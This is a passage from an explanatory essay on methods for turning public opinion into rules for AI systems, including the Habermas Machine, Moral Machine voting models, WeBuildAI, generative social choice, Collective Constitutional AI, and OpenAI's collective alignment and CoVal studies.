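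The machine did only modestly better than amateur mediators, and a professional might have done better. Neither side's statements went through a round of criticism in this comparison. In three other sets of groups where the machine revised its statement after criticism, people preferred the revised version to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 people, in which some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that wasn't given the criticisms. Participants still ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

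The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by the gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed with a position, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points and an evenly split group scores 0. According to The Guardian, the average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to a group moving from a 50–50 split to 54–46. Groups whose members read each other's opinions without a mediator showed no such change. The same team replicated the convergence in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

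Agreement can come at a minority's expense, and support for the majority's position did grow, but the statements still seem to have taken dissenters' views into account. After the first round, they gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, they gave minority views more than their share, perhaps because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. The extra weight may help a group find wording that everyone can accept, but a company that took the final statement as a summary of public opinion would overestimate how many people held the minority view.

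### Should a mediator aim for agreement?

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine's biases explained the shifts in opinion and concluded that they didn't. That result applies to the version they tested, so a system built on another language model would need its own check. Anyone can inspect the voting rule and argue for a different one, but bias in the model that writes the drafts, or in the one that predicts people's rankings, is much harder to find. The participants' votes are a partial safeguard, because people can reject a bad draft but can't choose a good one that the machine never showed them.

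The machine also doesn't inform people about the issue. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that it looks for common ground among participants who are already informed. A deliberative poll supplies briefing materials and experts, which also influence participants. Without them, a group that shares a false belief can agree on a statement that includes it, and this will count as a success.

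Other critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted people to organise discussion around consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with letting them reason for themselves. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimise, what data to train on and how to combine rankings already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for. With Oleart, she also warns that such technical fixes can take the politics out of political questions. A Communications of the ACM blog post, *Computation and Deliberation*, accepts the experimental results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion.

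A consensus statement is useful to a company that wants one paragraph most people can accept. But if the company wants to know what the public thinks, a statement written to win approval may hide the disagreement it most needs to see. If Ann, Ben and Cara all agreed that "chatbots should respect users while avoiding serious harm", they would still disagree just as much about lock-picking. The company could publish the original opinions and the votes with the final statement, so that readers can see how much disagreement the wording hides.

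The machine hasn't removed the limit on how many people can take part either. It can process hundreds of opinions quickly, but each person still has to write one, read the drafts, rank them and come back with criticisms. *Habermolt* (2026) calls this demand on people's attention the remaining bottleneck and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

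## Can statistical models of voters stand in for the voters?

Some decisions come too often or too fast for people to vote on each one. A dispatcher at a food charity may have to place over 100 donations in a day, and a self-driving car whose brakes fail has a fraction of a second to respond. In 2017 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his colleagues suggested that people answer some questions in advance. A program would use the answers to build a model of each person's judgments, and the models would vote whenever a decision came up.

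### The Moral Machine

The first large attempt used data collected for another purpose. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. The characters included a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. The site gathered 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Respondents preferred to save people over animals (PBS, *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?*, 2018), and most would spare law-abiding bystanders over jaywalkers (MIT News). Preferences varied by culture, and the countries fell into three broad clusters.

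Awad and colleagues wanted to understand how people judge. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million of the comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could make the choice itself. It works in four steps:

1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes. A list of 23 features describes each outcome, such as how many people of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally.
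2. The system learns a weight for each feature from each voter's answers. The probability that a voter picks outcome x over outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where β is the voter's list of weights and Φ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.
3. It averages everyone's weights into one summary model.
4. In an emergency, it scores the available outcomes with the summary model and picks the highest.

The second step is close to training a small reward model for each voter. The third step saves time, because a car can't run 1.3 million models in the moments before a collision.

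Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters after the averaging, because the option with the highest average score is a winner under the Borda count, the Copeland rule and many other rules. Removing a losing option doesn't change the result under Borda or Copeland. In an earlier example, by contrast, 23 voters produced three different winners under three rules. The rules agree here because the summary model treats all disagreement as symmetrical noise around one set of weights, so the averaging has already removed the conflicts that lead voting rules to different winners.

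How averaging settles voters' disagreements matters a good deal to minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives an example of two people who both want fewer deaths, but one would rather sacrifice pedestrians and the other passengers. If 70% of voters care only about one feature and 30% care only about another, with weights of equal size, the result depends on how the features are related. When the features vary independently and by similar amounts (on a bell curve), the minority gets its way in about 26% of the cases where the groups disagree. When the two groups want exactly opposite things, the minority never gets its way. With a separate majority vote on each case, the minority would lose every dispute in both situations. Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because the formula treats consistency as a sign of strong preference.

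Later researchers have kept the models separate. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) learned one model per country and let the countries vote, using rules meant to give each group a fair share of wins over a series of decisions. Taking turns is a sensible way to choose music for an office, but it would be a terrible justification to give the family of someone killed in a car crash. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also treats countries as voters. It uses 137 of them and excludes any country whose model gets fewer than half of its own training answers right. Most of the models presumably do much better than that, but the threshold is no higher than chance. Giving each country one vote also hides the views of people who disagree with most of their compatriots.

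Noothigattu and colleagues tested the original system by comparing the summary model's choices with a Borda count over the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The summary therefore represents the individual models well, but this comparison doesn't measure how accurately those models represent the people. Each person had answered about 14 questions on average, which is too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many voters, which it should unless the errors lean in the same direction.

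### A food charity's algorithm

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried the idea on a smaller scale, with voters who knew the subject well. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops to recipient organisations. Dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so this can also keep food from the people who need it most.

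The researchers built 23 models, one each for three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as a single volunteer) and six donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, how long they had waited since their last donation, and a few other features. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. They then saw how these rules and the model learned from their answers handled new cases, and chose one to represent them without being told which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

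Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 50 new questions per person. Across the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rules 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 94% down to 56%, which is barely better than chance.

One participant chose his handwritten rules even though they predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case choices. A staff member's rules favoured poorer areas, while her choices put more weight on travel time, and she decided that her choices were more realistic. People don't always want the more accurate model to represent them, so researchers have to ask which one they prefer.

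When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought some groups should count for more than others. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. There were three staff and six volunteers, so each staff member had nearly five times as much influence as each volunteer. The people who eat the food had no models, and staff of the recipient organisations represented them.

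Lee and colleagues then simulated the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done:

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = everyone gets the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
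| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure, at least on paper. Picking recipients at random would have been even more equal, with a Gini index of 32. Most of the improvement in equality could therefore have been achieved without votes, by stopping dispatchers from choosing the same places out of habit. The votes did more for poorer areas, which random choice doesn't favour. It would also be useful to compare the algorithm with a simple formula written by the staff in an afternoon. If the formula did as well, the case for the models would rest on their legitimacy, which is still a serious argument.

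The results on legitimacy were good. Participants said that being consulted made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust the charity more, and nearly all were glad that a human dispatcher would make the final choice from a list of twelve. The exception on trust was a volunteer who trusted the charity less after noticing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and income, though she still thought the algorithm was fair. Her reaction seems reasonable, and it's a reason to show people each other's models.

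### A few statements for many opinions

These systems choose among options that somebody else has listed. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the options as well. People describe their views on an issue in their own words. The model predicts how each person would rate any statement, and writes statements that a given group might support. A voting procedure then picks a small set of statements, or *slate*, that represents everyone in proportion. A slate can contain statements that contradict each other, whereas the Habermas Machine looks for one statement that the whole group can accept.

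Suppose 100 people are to be represented by five statements, with 20 people assigned to each. The procedure looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, then repeats the search with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that the result has a property called *balanced justified representation*. This means that if 20 or more people would all rate the same statement at or above some level, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate at least that highly.

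The proof starts from the moment when the procedure first assigns a member of any such group to a statement. The whole group was still available until then, so the procedure could have picked the group's own statement. It picked one whose 20th-highest rating was at least as high. The member is among the 20 who like that statement most, and so must rate it at the group's level or better.

The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including ones nobody has thought of, which no ordinary ballot can do. But it assumes perfect predictions, and it's weaker than it sounds because satisfying one member of a group of 20 is enough to meet it.

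Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions by giving it a person's written answers and ratings of four statements, then having it predict their rating of a fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two actual ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. These participants had typically spent 26 minutes writing about abortion, so a company with only a sentence or two from each user should expect less accurate predictions.

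In the August 2024 pilot, 100 Americans gave their views on abortion policy, and the system produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. Another 100 Americans then rated the statements. Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating, and 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

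That figure is best judged against a baseline, because assigning people to statements after they have given their ratings helps any slate. When the researchers just asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, the figure was 78. The full procedure also did better on a test of its guarantee, which looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the rival slate. The largest such group had five people for the procedure's slate and nine for the slate from the simple request, and it would take 20 to break the guarantee. The procedure is an improvement, but a fairly small one on a subject where Americans' opinions are already well known and fall into clear groups.

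Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extend the guarantee to imperfect predictions. The guarantee weakens gradually as prediction errors grow, so a group has to be larger, and its neglect more serious, before it is protected. They also limit the total length of the slate. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would mislead a reader, so their method gives the majority view nine-tenths of the words.

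### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers can go further by asking a language model how people would answer instead of surveying most of them. They give the model a description of a person and ask it to reply as that person would.

The best-known result is from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use the transcripts to predict each person's answers to a long social survey. The model matched 69% of the answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the researchers describe the model as 85% as accurate as the participants (69/81). Models given only demographic details scored 71% on this relative measure.

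Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. They built simulated versions of a panel of Americans from hundreds of each person's earlier answers and tested them in 19 new studies. The simulations were about 75% accurate, but so were simulations based on demographics alone, and the correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because many questions have a typical answer. A model that always predicts something near that answer will usually be close, but its predictions will contain almost no information about how people differ.

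Models can do better with groups, though they tend to lose the variety within them. Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT reproduced Americans' average feelings towards various social groups fairly well, but with much less spread than real people show. This can happen when a model gives each person their group's most likely answer. Suppose 60% of young people and 40% of old people support a policy, and the two groups are the same size. The model will have every young person in favour and every old person against. It gets the national figure right, at 50%, and is correct about 60% of individuals, but it turns a 20-point gap between generations into a 100-point gap. If the model instead draws answers at random in each group's actual proportions, the variety returns but individual accuracy falls to 52%.

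Errors about minorities are more serious. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. When prompted to answer as a member of a group, the models often gave answers closer to what outsiders thought the group would say than to what members said. Peng and colleagues also found that their simulations were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or more extreme politics. Simulations may therefore be least accurate for people who are already hard to reach with surveys.

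A model can predict most people's votes correctly and still get the result wrong if it misjudges one side more often than the other. Suppose 55% of people support a policy, and a model correctly predicts 75% of the supporters and 95% of the opponents. It's right about 84% of people, yet it predicts 43.5% support, so the wrong side wins. Simulating more people wouldn't fix this, because the model would make the same errors at the same rates.

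Researchers can use a small survey of real people to correct a large simulation. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this called prediction-powered inference, which measures the model's error on the people surveyed and subtracts it from the simulation's estimate. If a model predicts 62% support nationally, but among 500 real respondents it predicts 60% when the truth is 52%, the corrected estimate is 54%. Simulation can therefore usefully supplement a survey but can't replace one, and the correction will be very rough for a minority with only five members in the real sample. Newer language models will probably predict better than the ones in these tests, but nobody will know by how much, or for whom, without asking real people.

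### Does a prediction count as consent?

Predicting that someone would agree to something, even perfectly, is not the same as getting their agreement. A bank that correctly predicts a customer would accept a loan still needs the customer's signature. Visitors to the Moral Machine played an online game, and none of them authorised a car to act on their answers.

Defenders can reply that people already let others decide for them, and that a model trained on someone's judgements may represent them more closely than a member of parliament does. That's a fair point about accuracy, but voters can also choose their representatives, see how they voted and remove them. WeBuildAI came close to giving participants this kind of control by letting them inspect their models and pick the one they wanted. For high-stakes cases, Fish and colleagues also suggest having participants vote on the slate alongside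 statements that other participants had written. The slate would stand only if none of those statements showed that it had passed over a large enough group. A company that simulates its users without telling them gives them neither control over their models nor a vote on the results.

### Views that change

A model also reflects only what someone thought when they answered. People often change their answers to hard moral questions within days, sometimes for good reasons. While writing her rules, one volunteer at the food charity realised that she had been inconsistent about the size of the recipient organisation, and decided it shouldn't matter. A model trained on her first answers would have kept giving weight to size.

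Retraining is the obvious remedy, and 13 of the charity's participants answered another 50 to 100 questions for this reason. A developer could also give each model an expiry date, after which it loses its vote until its owner has reviewed and approved some recent decisions. This would take up some of the time that the models were supposed to save participants, though far less than voting on every donation. It's harder to deal with arguments that nobody had heard when the model was trained, because the model would be predicting a person's response to something that person hasn't yet thought about.

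### Dilemmas between strangers

The questions may be the weakest part of the Moral Machine. Real drivers almost never choose between two groups of identifiable strangers whose deaths are certain. The website also forced people to pick one group over the other. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option in 2020 to treat everyone in a dilemma equally, most respondents preferred cars that ignored features such as gender and social status. Anyone who learned weights from the original answers would have concluded that the public wanted cars to consider these features. A German government commission on automated driving had already said in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by age or gender.

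Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the features are contentious, and that the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. They would use the models only after every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law had left the choice open. This restriction makes the system much less objectionable, but it also means the system would rarely be used. Self-driving cars constantly distribute risk between strangers in less dramatic ways, for example when they leave a cyclist more or less room as a lorry comes the other way. Survey questions about that trade-off could include realistic probabilities, and a car would use the answers every day.

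## How have companies turned public views into rules for their models?

Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have each asked around a thousand people at a time how a chatbot should behave, and have used some of the answers to train a model or edit a rulebook. Both companies describe these projects as experiments. People other than the participants make choices at each step between the public's answers and the final rules, so these steps matter as much as the answers.

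In one of the first exercises, in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenAI to have 1,000 Americans rank statements about making AI safe for the public. The resulting list of priorities didn't specify how a model should behave. If people worry most about relying too heavily on AI, for example, someone still has to decide what a chatbot should do differently when a student asks it to write an essay. Later that year, the same group worked with Anthropic on a project that included training a model.

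### Collecting statements with Polis

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial without that filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own, but can't reply to each other. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic already used for Claude. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant.

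The moderators based some of their decisions about relevance on feasibility. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an agent with access to email could report illegal activity, so it is now worth knowing whether the public thinks it should.

Polis then groups people who vote alike. It treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the rows differ most. This places everyone on a flat map, with like-minded voters close together. K-means clustering divides the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Here it found two groups.

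Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by how well they did in both groups:

- group-aware consensus = (probability that someone in group A agrees) × (probability that someone in group B agrees)

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score among them was 0.723. To reach that score, a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% of each to agree. If one group agreed unanimously, at least 72% of the other still had to agree.

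This formula ignores the size of the groups. Suppose group A has 900 people and group B has 100. A statement supported by 95% of A and 60% of B has 91.5% support overall, but it scores 0.57 and fails. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74 and passes. The rule therefore protects a minority from the majority, but only if the minority votes differently enough to form its own cluster. If people with disabilities, for example, shared a strong view on three statements but otherwise voted like everyone else, the formula would give them no extra protection.

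Requiring agreement between the groups also removes the hardest questions. Anthropic's 2023 blog post about the project gives two examples of statements that were left out because the groups didn't agree on them. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A chatbot still has to handle requests where these values conflict, and the public's constitution has no guidance for them.

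### From votes to a trained model

The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained a model by Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers had published in 2022. In outline:

1. The model answers prompts that invite harmful replies, criticises its own answers using the principles, and rewrites them. It then trains on the rewritten answers.
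2. The model produces pairs of responses to more prompts. For each pair, it reads a principle drawn at random and judges which response fits that principle better.
3. These judgements train a reward model, along with human ratings of helpfulness.
4. The reward model's scores guide the final training, as in ordinary RLHF.

In the second step, principles replace the raters. If each principle is equally likely to be drawn and one response beats another under 60% of them, about 60% of the labels will favour it. A standard reward model ranks responses roughly as a Borda count would, so the result is roughly a Borda count of principles instead of people. Each principle gets one vote, whether it barely passed the threshold or had almost everyone's support. Merging duplicates therefore matters too. Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times, which gave the idea more influence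 than a single mention would.

Two of the public's principles say that responses should be as "unbiased and objective as possible" and should give "clear and concise answers". If a user asks whether nuclear power is safe, a long, balanced answer may fit the first principle better and a short one the second. No participant said how to trade these off, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left it to the model. People can therefore mostly agree on each principle and still disagree a lot about answers, as in the discursive dilemma.

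### What the public's constitution changed

To see what difference the public had made, the researchers trained a second model on Anthropic's existing constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

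| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons. The 22-point gap means raters would pick the model with Anthropic's constitution as the more harmless one about 53% of the time. The gap was just large enough to be statistically significant, but few users would notice it.

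The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of the BBQ test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. BBQ measures how often a model falls back on a stereotype when the given facts can't settle a question, such as which of two people committed a crime. A model that more readily says it can't tell will do well, so the public's emphasis on objectivity could explain much of the result. Huang and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

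On a test that compares a model's opinions with those of Americans across the political spectrum, the public model matched every group less closely, by two or three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. This isn't necessarily a failure, because people can want a chatbot to keep quiet about politics without wanting to keep quiet themselves. A company that trained a chatbot to copy the public's opinions would miss this preference.

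When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was real, and the other declined to answer. The public model also tended to argue against harmful ideas where the other refused to discuss them. The researchers wrote some of their prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

### Claude's later constitutions

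The public model was a research project, and Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public's. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, about respecting disability rights.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that mostly explains reasons instead of listing one-line principles. The company said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, but its announcement described no survey, vote or panel of the public. Anthropic ran its two large studies of public opinion, the Public Record and the interviews with Claude users, in the last weeks of 2025, probably too late to influence the text much. Judging by what the company has disclosed, the public had a smaller formal role in the 2026 constitution than in the 2023 experiment. A few ideas from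 that experiment may survive in the new document, but outsiders can't easily tell.

### Ten experiments and a problem with timing

OpenAI took a broader approach in May 2023 with its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways of consulting the public. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One of the ten projects was the research on generative social choice, which represents many opinions with a few statements. OpenAI said from the start that it didn't intend the results to be binding, at least for now.

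In its January 2024 summary of the lessons, OpenAI reported that many teams had found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some of this is probably the inconsistency that researchers find whenever they ask people the same question twice, and some may be a response to news. OpenAI concluded that a good process should reach people's more stable values and also be repeated often enough to detect real changes. These aims conflict because a thorough process is expensive to repeat. A sensible compromise would be to run a small survey every few months and a full deliberation only when the survey results change.

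Another of the ten teams, led by Andrew Konya, held online discussions about how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. GPT-4 drafted policy clauses from the points that participants from different backgrounds agreed on. Experts and members of the public then revised the draft, and the public voted on the final version. Overall support for the three policies ranged from 75% to 81%, and was at least 70% in every demographic group the team measured. The process involved more than 1,500 people, took two weeks, and cost around $10,000.

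### Asking which value is wiser

A third grant went to the Meaning Alignment Institute, whose researchers Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman set out the *moral graph* in a 2024 paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They asked people what a chatbot should pay attention to in a particular situation, because they wanted to avoid both preferences, which may be impulsive, and broad principles, which are too vague to settle a case.

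A participant reads a message that someone might send to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. A language model then interviews the participant about how the chatbot should respond and why. If the participant says "tell her to talk to her parents", the model asks what that would achieve and continues until it can write a short description of the underlying value, such as helping her find people she can trust.

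Participants then read a story about someone who used to go by one value and now goes by another, and they judge whether this person has become wiser. Each "yes" adds an arrow to the graph, from the old value to the one considered wiser in that context. A scoring method like the one Google originally used for web pages finds the values with the most support, giving more weight to arrows from values that many other arrows point to.

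In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, 89% said the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out on top. On the abortion question, values from women who had sought advice about abortion themselves often rose to the top, although nobody had designated them as experts. This is an advantage over a poll, which counts each person's first answer equally, because one participant's experience can persuade the others.

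But the moral graph assumes that "wiser" means something similar to people who disagree. A devout participant may see a move from obeying scripture to trusting one's own judgement as a loss, while a secular one sees growth. The graph then records whichever view is more common in the sample, so it would amount to majority rule. The arrows could also form a circle, like any set of majority judgements. Because a language model writes the stories, it could make the new value sound better than the old one. Researchers could check for this by showing half the participants each story in reverse. The 2024 paper doesn't train a model on the graph, so the trial shows that people liked the process, but not whether they would like the chatbot.

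### Testing the Model Spec on a thousand people

After the grants, OpenAI set up a team to work on what it calls collective alignment. By February 2025, the company had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people to develop ways of taking much broader public input, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In August it published a fuller study, *Collective alignment* (2025).

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible responses to each. Three responses reflected different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four and gave their reasons. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec, which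 is long.

OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by how well they followed the spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

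This result doesn't quite mean that the public agrees with 80% of the Model Spec. Developers train reasoning models partly on human preferences, so the ranker may have picked responses that people like regardless of what the Spec says. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected its rankings. It could estimate the effect by having the same model rank the responses without reading the Spec. The Spec's text would explain little of the agreement if the model still agreed with people 78% of the time, and much more if it agreed only 60% of the time. The Spec is also vague enough for different models to apply it differently.

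OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording, and tested whether the ranker agreed with people more often when given that wording. In the other, a researcher read the rankings and reasons and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' comments supported them. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, such as people wanting the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. No researcher could read the comments of a million people, but the automated method rewards wording that changes the ranker's behaviour, and participants wouldn't always recognise that wording as their view.

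### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

The proposals then went to internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey hadn't covered. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, describes three outcomes:

| Subject | What many participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted, as a clarification |
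| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | More of it | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission | Deferred until it had done more research and product work |

The adopted change was small. The old text already allowed general persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. On erotica, the participants mostly agreed with a position OpenAI already held in principle. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but the company then postponed it.

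Of these three requests, OpenAI immediately adopted only the one that clarified what it already allowed. The erotica request agreed with the company's position in principle, but that wasn't enough to get a change, and OpenAI refused the request that went against its policy. The list may be incomplete, but it fits the company's own account. OpenAI distinguished clarifications from changes of principle, and said it was less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority in the Model Spec.

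OpenAI has a good argument for refusing tailored political content. The danger comes from a campaign that sends a different leaflet to each of ten million voters. Participants ranked four responses to a single request, so they saw only one leaflet for one voter, which looks harmless. Norvig's petrol buyers likewise each see only their own purchase. But this is also a criticism of the survey, because nothing in the task brought the larger risk to mind. OpenAI could have described that risk and asked again, but it didn't, so we don't know whether participants would still have wanted tailored content. If most had, the company would have had to explain why it was overruling an informed public.

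### Do the changes last?

The changes reached the Model Spec. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the entry for 12 September 2025 credits the collective alignment process with several improvements, though it doesn't list them. The entries for the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no such input and cover subjects such as users in distress, emotional reliance on chatbots, and teenagers.

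On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company's note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, says the revision also changed some default behaviours. It doesn't mention public input, though a short note could easily leave out a consultation. A rewrite on this scale can undo a clause that participants influenced, and OpenAI has no stated duty to consult them first.

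OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change to the spec, and that a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI says that many changes since 2024 have come from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that "humanity should be in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped, a high standard that a company only partly meets if it consults the public and then decides for itself.

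### Criteria written by the crowd

A ranking shows which response people prefer but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) used another part of the same OpenAI study to record the reasons. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants saw six criteria that a response might meet, such as "present arguments both for and against". They rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own.

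After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. It comes in two versions. The full version keeps all usable criteria, including ones that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the answer contain no moral or religious commentary, and another is that it include relevant Islamic context. For the core version, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four per prompt, choosing compatible ones with the highest average ratings.

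This pruning favours the majority. Suppose 60% of participants rate four criteria 8 and everything else 0, while the other 40% do the same for four different criteria. The majority's criteria average 4.8 and the minority's 3.2, so the majority's criteria take all four places. A proportional rule would give the minority one or two. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

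The full version keeps the minority's criteria, but its scoring rule can still hide disagreement. Each criterion that a response meets adds its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and another eight rate it −10, the average is 0 and the criterion has no effect on the score, the same as if nobody cared about it. The fourth root also gives individuals a lot of influence. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average adds 12 points, while one that a single participant writes and rates at 10 adds 10 points, even though nobody else saw it.

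Even the pruned criteria can conflict. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the core version requires the chatbot to keep a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people agree with that affirmation, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs would see that it isn't neutral.

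Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. For each of up to 20 prompts, they ranked the original study's favorite response and two rewrites of it. Given two responses, a person preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order.

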